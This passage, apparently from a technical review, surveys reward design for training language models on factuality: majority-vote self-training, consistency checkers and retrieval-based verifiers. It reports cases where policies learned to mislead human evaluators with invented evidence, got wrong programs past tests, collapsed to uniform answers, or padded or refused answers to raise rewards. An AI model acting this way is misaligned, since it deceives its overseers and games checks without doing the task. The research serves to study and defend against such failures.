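| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer. In one case it argued first for option A and ended up arguing for option B, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Wrong programs also began to pass all the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models misled people far less often.

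Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The training code also cut the stories so short that the policy lacked the information it needed in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases.

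They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They do not count this as reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. By that definition, training that only made the 20 inconsistent responses coherent would not be reward hacking either, because the error rate would stay at 40 per cent.

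In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues inspected only the programming task, and they did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward model. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, the original researchers say they withheld the story on purpose. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that truncation is common in popular training software.

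The critique makes the original study weaker evidence about ordinary training on human feedback but more relevant to consistency checking. The reward model did not have the story, so it needed outside knowledge to catch a false claim about the plot, and training produced better arguments but not more right answers. Supplying the story made a large difference to accuracy even with the newer model.

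### Rewarding the majority answer

A developer without correct answers can also reward agreement between samples. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each math problem and gave a reward of 1 to every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. At each step, they updated the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and took a new vote.

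At first, rewarding the policy for agreement among its sampled answers worked about as well as training on correct answers. At its best, the policy was roughly twice as accurate on held-out problems as before training. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving the policy. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the policy had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the maximum reward because all the samples agree.

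Majority voting can also make a policy worse on a single question without such a general collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the policy towards its most likely answer to a prompt, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a policy dates the bridge to 1932 in 40 per cent of samples and to 1931, the right year, in 35 per cent. Training would push 1932 towards 100 per cent and 1931 towards zero. Further sampling can't reveal the resulting self-consistent error.

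Average scores can hide these losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained by majority vote lost the right answer on 21.6 per cent of problems and gained it on only 0.7 per cent, although average accuracy per sample stayed flat or rose. In another run they cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

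### Why wrong votes can still help

The early gains can occur even if the majority is often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way training combines prompts. Each update adds up the adjustments from many prompts and applies the total to the whole model. In typical batches, a prompt's own adjustment accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output for that prompt. Adjustments from wrong labels therefore mostly cancel when they point in unrelated directions, while those from right labels add up.

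The effect was measured by the cosine between each reward's expected update and the one from correct answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.997 with majority voting. It stayed at about 1 when 20 per cent of the correct rewards were flipped at random, but fell to 0.287 when a similar share was flipped by a rule based on response length. Errors from a shared rule don't cancel because they push the update in the same direction on every prompt.

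A consistency checker also makes the same kind of mistake on every prompt, accepting wrong responses that are coherent. Its mistakes are therefore unlikely to cancel out as wrong votes do. The deviation could still be small at first. An ordinary reward model, which also favours certain kinds of response on every prompt, had a cosine of 0.982.

Even majority voting did worse than training on correct answers. After 20 steps with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with vote-based rewards and to 84.5 per cent with rewards based on correct answers. Wilson and colleagues also expect majority voting to do worse where many prompts share an error, such as a widespread misconception.

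### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to preserve the early gains. One was to stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a small labeled set, 1 per cent of DAPO. Another was to collect all the votes in advance from the original model, so that the policy couldn't change its own labels. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably.

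In one study, taking the votes in advance kept training stable and gave about the same performance. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that correct answers would give. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses rephrased questions. In tests on three Qwen models, its votes stayed accurate, while those from ordinary majority voting became much less accurate.

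None of these rewards contains new information about which answers are right. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilizing methods without an external signal delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. In the studies they review, a modest amount of outside checking helped much more. When a proof checker had to confirm the majority answer, policies averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on correct answers. In another study, adding correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately. For factual claims, rewards based on retrieved evidence could help in a similar way.

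### When true answers are the easiest to keep consistent

Training against a consistency checker can make a policy more truthful if correcting an error is easier than hiding it. Arithmetic errors are often impossible to hide because a checker can redo the calculation. A false claim that affects many others is also hard to hide. If a prompt gives the dates of a bridge's funding, construction and first accident, a wrong opening year may conflict with several of them. A person's birthday may not affect anything else in the response, so a false one is as easy to keep consistent as the true one.

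The result also depends on what the policy already knows. If it usually recalls that a gross is 144 and only occasionally writes 120, changing the 120 is probably the easier way to make a solution consistent. If it usually writes 120, consistency training may remove the few solutions that use 144.

Agreement between samples is most useful when right answers match and wrong answers vary. Suppose ten samples contain one wrong answer three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The majority vote picks a wrong label, but seven of the ten samples still get the correct reward of 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run that began with only 37 per cent of majority labels correct but 92 per cent of individual rewards correct. Wrong answers that come from a popular misconception would not vary in this way.

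Training on votes can also correct errors, not just make them more uniform. Wilson and colleagues tested 66 hard problems outside the training data for which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The policy had apparently improved at methods that many problems share.

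The effect of training a model against a consistency checker seems to depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models with strong preparation in mathematics and science improved under rewards based on their own outputs. Llama models did not generalize in the same way, and neither did Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data. A small Llama model succeeded after further pretraining on mathematics and training on examples with written-out reasoning.

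Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and science problems, where learning one method helps with many questions. Correct labels for unrelated facts, such as birthdays, may not reinforce one another much across a batch, even if the errors cancel. Consistency training could still make a policy more reliable on facts it usually recalls correctly. It could also reduce false claims by teaching the policy to leave out details, since a response that gives no date can't contradict itself about one. But the checker would reward omitting a true date as much as omitting a false one.

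## Factuality rewards that use outside evidence

Retrieval can turn an error that needs outside knowledge to detect into a conflict between two texts. Given a dictionary entry that defines a gross as 144, a checker with no factual knowledge of its own can reject the pencil solution that uses 120.

A verifier that is given outside evidence needs to check whether claims are consistent with it. Error injection is a natural way to teach this skill, because an editor can make a claim contradict a document without knowing whether the document is true. FactCC, a 2019 summary checker, learned from edits of this kind, and MiniCheck, a small 2024 fact-checking model, also learned from synthetic data. But training on injected errors doesn't guarantee the skill. Detectors trained this way did little better than chance on natural errors in one-sentence BBC summaries, even though they could compare each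 summary with its article.

The checker's verdict also depends on which document it receives.

| Size of a gross in the document | Size in the solution | Verdict from the document | Is the solution right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 144 | Supported | Yes |
| 144 | 120 | Contradicted | No |
| Not given | 144 | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Not given | 120 | Cannot tell | No |
| 120 | 144 | Contradicted | Yes |
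| 120 | 120 | Supported | No |

A document can mislead a checker even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a search for "gross" might return an entry for "small gross", which correctly gives 120, and a careless checker would then approve the wrong solution.

### From a response to a number

A biography or an explanation makes many claims, so most evidence-based rewards come from a pipeline with four stages:

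1. A language model splits the response into short claims that someone could check separately.
2. A search engine or an index finds passages relevant to each claim.
3. A model judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. A program combines the verdicts into one number.

If the response makes *T* claims and the passages support *S* of them, its *factual precision* is *S*/*T*. Precision doesn't measure how much the response leaves out, so some evaluations add a recall score, min(1, *S*/*K*), where *K* is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. F1@*K* combines precision and recall.

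Researchers first built such pipelines for evaluation. FActScore checks claims mainly against Wikipedia, while VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with web search. Both are slow for training, which needs scores for thousands of responses. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with operations run one after another, FActScore took 198 seconds and made about 52 searches, while VeriScore took 235 seconds and made about 33. Running the operations in parallel cut both times to about 11 seconds.

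### Rewarding supported claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used precision to rank a policy's own responses. For each instruction that called for facts, they sampled several responses and paired the highest-precision response with the lowest. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They used separate pairs to train the policy to follow instructions. With Llama-2 70B, FActScore on biographies was 47.9, compared with 42.3 after standard training.

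A pilot study with Llama-2 7B shows why Lin and colleagues used the policy's own responses. Giving the model retrieved documents raised its FActScore on biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote without documents. When the trained model wrote without documents, it scored 23.5, and its false claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. Training instead on unaided biographies ranked by FActScore gave a score of 41.6. They suggest that the document-aided biographies contained facts the model hadn't already learned, so training taught it to write unfamiliar details without teaching it which were true.

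KnowRL, a method by Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, applies the pipeline to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In the first version, a correct answer earns 2 points. A wrong answer earns

−1 + min(*S*/15, 1),

where *S* is the number of claims in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports. A correct format adds 1 point and a faulty one subtracts 1. Unsupported claims cost nothing, so a wrong answer after 15 supported claims and 30 false ones gets the same reward as one after 15 supported claims alone.

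Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reward that also considers detail and relevance. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a reproduction study, call the method FactGRPO. Its reward is

*S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*,

where *J* is 1 if a language model judge prefers the response to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1.

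The first term discourages guessing, because an extra claim raises it on average only if the claim's chance of being supported is above the term's current value. For example, if a response has 8 supported claims out of 10, the term is 8/11, or about 0.73. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being supported changes the expected value to (8 + *p*)/12, which is higher only if *p* is above 8/11.

The same rule encourages safe claims that nobody asked for. When asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, an early version of the policy said he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. By contrast, "I don't know" contains no claims, so its first term is 0.

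The same problem appears in the ablations, where the researchers trained with parts of the reward removed. The win rate below is the share of responses that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
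| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest precision and the most detail had the lowest win rate. The researchers trained with their own faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, but people did not check the results. The researchers acknowledge that the policy may therefore have learned some habits that score well on VeriScore.

### Rewarding the absence of contradictions

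Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the count of supported claims with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole response with the retrieved passages and looks only for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. The verifier's task is almost entirely consistency checking, with the documents supplying the facts.

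Training with the binary reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long responses from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, went from 54.7 to 53.9. A VeriScore-based reward reduced the share to 40.6 per cent but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 42.2. A reward from a judge without documents raised the share to 65.4 per cent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

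A binary reward strongly favours short responses because every claim must pass. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a response with 10 claims gets the reward 60 per cent of the time and one with 20 claims only 36 per cent. The policy's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, though the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A penalty for departing from the original model kept the responses from shrinking further. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the policy wrote brief, uninformative responses.

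The reward also accepts "I don't know", since that contradicts nothing. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained policy declined 55.2 per cent of questions and was right on 40.2 per cent of the rest, compared with 22.3 per cent accuracy before training. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before, which suggests that it had become better at choosing when to answer, with no clear gain in factual knowledge.

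A false claim gets the full reward if none of the retrieved passages covers it. The researchers collected up to ten web pages in advance for each prompt by searching for the content of an existing response, so a policy that mentioned other details could often escape checking. The policy doesn't seem to have relied on this much. The biography test required support for each claim, so moving false claims to details that no passage covered would not have improved the results.

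*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this reward and the VeriScore-based one as its two representative baselines. The two rewards differ most in how they treat missing evidence.

| Reward | Effect of adding a claim that no document covers | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Lowers it | No claims to score |
| KnowRL, first version | None | −1, plus credit for supported reasoning |
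| FactGRPO | Lowers it | 0, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | None | 1 |

The KnowRL row leaves out the points for format.

### When the document misleads

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, argue that checking answers against documents can make a reward model trust the documents too much. In their example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document gives 1949 as the publication year, and the answer gives the same year for the writing, which they date to 1948. A stricter reading of the document would also have helped here, because a publication date doesn't show when Orwell wrote the book.

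The thinking-supervised reward model first judges whether each sentence is faithful to the documents, then reasons about whether it is correct. One group of annotators labeled the training data for faithfulness, and another labeled it for correctness using web searches and reference works. The data therefore includes sentences that are faithful but wrong and sentences that are unfaithful but right, like those in the last two rows of the first table.

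The improvement in finding wrong sentences was small. A conventional process reward model had an F1 of 0.319. Adding the faithfulness judgement raised it to 0.324, adding the written reasoning to 0.338, and further reinforcement learning to 0.345. A high F1 is difficult to reach because wrong sentences were rare in the data, but a verifier at this level still misses or wrongly flags many sentences. Ma and colleagues nevertheless report gains of up to 30.3 per cent in correctness when they trained a policy using this model and a second model that scored usefulness.

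When the document is wrong, the verifier needs the fact in its weights or a better document to recognize that a sentence is correct. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code* that verifiers built from language models tend to lack the same rare facts as the policy. This is a serious problem for a verifier without documents but matters less when a good document supplies the fact.

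One proposed reward signal counts how often the main words of a sentence's subject and object occur near each other in Wikipedia. Among 700 sentences that people had checked, 23 per cent of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81 per cent of those with a count of at least 20. Rewards that included this signal improved accuracy for all six models on all five benchmarks. But the rewards also compared the answer with a known correct one, and this comparison had a much larger effect on the total reward, so the gains don't show how much the counts contributed.

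The count also ignores the relation between the subject and object, so "Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949" and "Orwell published *1984* in 1949" could get the same count. The count measures how often two things are mentioned together, which is useful evidence about rare or invented names but can't expose a false statement about a familiar pair.

### An independent comparison of five methods

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME, KnowRL, FactGRPO and two other methods. FactAlign uses search-based checks to label whole responses and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable. FAITH samples a model repeatedly to estimate whether it knows an answer, adds the estimate to the prompt, and rewards short answers that match a reference answer.

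They first tested each method in something close to its original setting, and none of the published results reproduced in full:

- FLAME's advantage over standard training on biographies was 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Its win rate for general helpfulness was 37.7 per cent, compared with 51.2.
- FactAlign's released model beat its base model by 2.7 points, but a retrained version did 2.6 points worse than its own base.
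- FactGRPO raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper.
- FAITH's last training stage added 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 in the comparable published test.

KnowRL's published gain reproduced, but it depends on the measure. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, while refusals rose from 10.2 to 93.0 per cent of all questions. Correct answers fell from nine to two, and wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33.

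The version of KnowRL that Amatya and colleagues describe gives the model 1 point for declining to answer. Leaving aside credit for supported reasoning, an attempt with probability *p* of being right earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so answering earns more than declining only if *p* is above two-thirds. In several of their training runs, the model ended up declining almost every question. They avoided this in one run by combining preliminary supervised training with a lower learning rate.

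All five methods in the main comparison were trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested in the same way. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The biography results use VeriScore, and the last column counts only claims that are supported and relevant to the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Precision after the relevance filter |
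|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Only two improvements over the base model were statistically significant, both on biographies after the relevance filter. FAITH's precision improved, but this was an artefact of its biographies usually being a few words long. FactGRPO's F1@*K* rose by 0.017. On SimpleQA, no method did significantly better than the base model.

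Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance. When they scored every method's responses with every method's reward, FLAME's reward scored the base model's responses higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's responses higher than the others, but only because the others failed its format check. KnowRL's fact-checking looks up Wikipedia pages by title, so it had little effect on open-ended prompts.

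They also found that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one policy wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. The response scored 0.93 on the precision term. The relevance term could have added only 0.1, so losing it barely lowered the reward.

These examples show that the reward has a loophole, but not that the policy learned to exploit it during training. Irrelevant supported claims appeared in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies, compared with a range of 36 to 46 per cent across all the methods that wrote at length. The average reward barely changed during one of the FactGRPO runs, from 0.704 to 0.718. The ablations by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues are better evidence that a policy learns to exploit the loophole, because the win rate fell as precision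 and detail rose.

The poor results on TruthfulQA don't seem to come from the rewards either. FactGRPO had already fallen to 23.6 per cent after its preliminary supervised training, and FAITH to 16.5 per cent. For all the methods with a separate supervised stage, the next stage changed the score little.

The comparison is a weak test of what the rewards could achieve. The researchers trained small adapters (LoRA) instead of all the weights, used smaller training budgets than the original papers, and ran each method once. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number. In FLAME's supervised stage, they reused responses from Llama-2 70B, although the method depends on using the policy's own responses. The study is good evidence that the published gains don't carry over easily to a modest training budget and a common test, but it leaves open whether the same rewards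 would work with full training.

Fan and colleagues also used KnowRL to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each model's average accuracy was lower after training than before. They too used a reduced training configuration.

### True claims without retrieved support

Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies a second time, using the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote at length. The base model's precision, for example, fell from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent on the same responses. The article supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. The change of source also moved FactGRPO and FLAME from slightly below the base model to above it.

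A reward based only on a person's Wikipedia article would treat many claims as errors because the article doesn't mention them. A policy trained on this reward would learn to keep to what Wikipedia covers. That might be acceptable for biographies of famous people, but the reward would penalize true details about people whose articles are short.

Web search causes the same problem less often. Two of the study's authors independently checked 300 claims, using only the retrieved evidence. They could label a claim as supported, not supported or impossible to judge. Both decided that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

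Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 per cent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 per cent of its rejections, so most of its errors were rejections of supported claims. If those rates held for all of the base model's biography claims, the model's precision would be about 57 per cent instead of 35. This estimate is rough because the annotators agreed on just 78 per cent of claims and the sample was balanced across VeriScore's verdicts.

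The relevance filter had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with its decision on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so the fall in precision after filtering overstates the amount of irrelevant material.

Better retrieval would correct some of these mistakes, but no search can verify a birthday that nobody recorded. A developer must still decide how the reward treats such claims, and Kang and colleagues described the trade-off. Crediting the claims encourages invention, while penalizing them also discourages true details. Excluding them from both *S* and *T* would remove the direct gain or loss, but a policy could still replace a claim that it expects a document to contradict with one that no document covers. Where false details are harmful, a developer might prefer a small penalty, which would make the reward conservative in Kang and colleagues'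 sense.

### Training data for evidence-based verifiers

A verifier that receives a document should be trained on errors it can't find without that document. Editors who insert a false fact should therefore propagate it through the later lines, because otherwise the text contradicts itself and the verifier can find the error without the document. Chi and Wang propagated errors in logic problems, but none of the studies above compares verifiers trained on propagated and unpropagated false facts.

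Pairing each claim with more than one document removes another shortcut. Suppose the data pair the solution that uses 120 with three documents: an entry that gives 144, an altered entry that gives 120, and a page on another subject. A verifier then can't infer the label from the solution's wording alone. Schuster and colleagues tested BERT on data built this way but didn't train on such data. A verifier trained on such pairs could learn to accept 120 whenever the document gives 120, even when the document is false. The data therefore need one label for support and another for truth, as in the work of Ma and colleagues.

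If a page is about a different subject from the claim, the verifier should label the claim "cannot tell". The verifier in *Veri-R1* (2025) chooses among three labels (support, refute and not enough information) and gets an additional reward for retrieving the right evidence, which guards against lucky guesses. But if the policy's reward counts "not enough information" as a failure, the third label makes no difference to the policy's training. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested nearly the opposite, rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted. The policy then produced statements that were correct but less relevant.

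Each injected error should also have a label showing whether a careful reader could find it without the document. Developers could then report a verifier's accuracy separately for inconsistency errors and outside-knowledge errors, with and without evidence. Li and colleagues did something similar when they trained a verifier for each of six error types, including factual inconsistencies, but they used math problems and gave the verifiers no documents.

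Including natural errors in training has the most evidence behind it. Human labels on natural errors improved summary checkers, but only for the same kind of summary. When Zeng and colleagues trained their process reward model, they found no significant benefit from adding injected errors to a large set of natural ones. Injected errors may still be useful where natural ones are rare or expensive to label.

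Data that are good for training a verifier can harm a policy. An accurate biography written with retrieved documents is a good positive example for a verifier that receives the same documents. But when Lin and colleagues used such biographies as preferred responses to train a policy that had no access to the documents, the policy hallucinated more. It was safer to make preference pairs from the policy's own responses, ranked by how well the evidence supported them.
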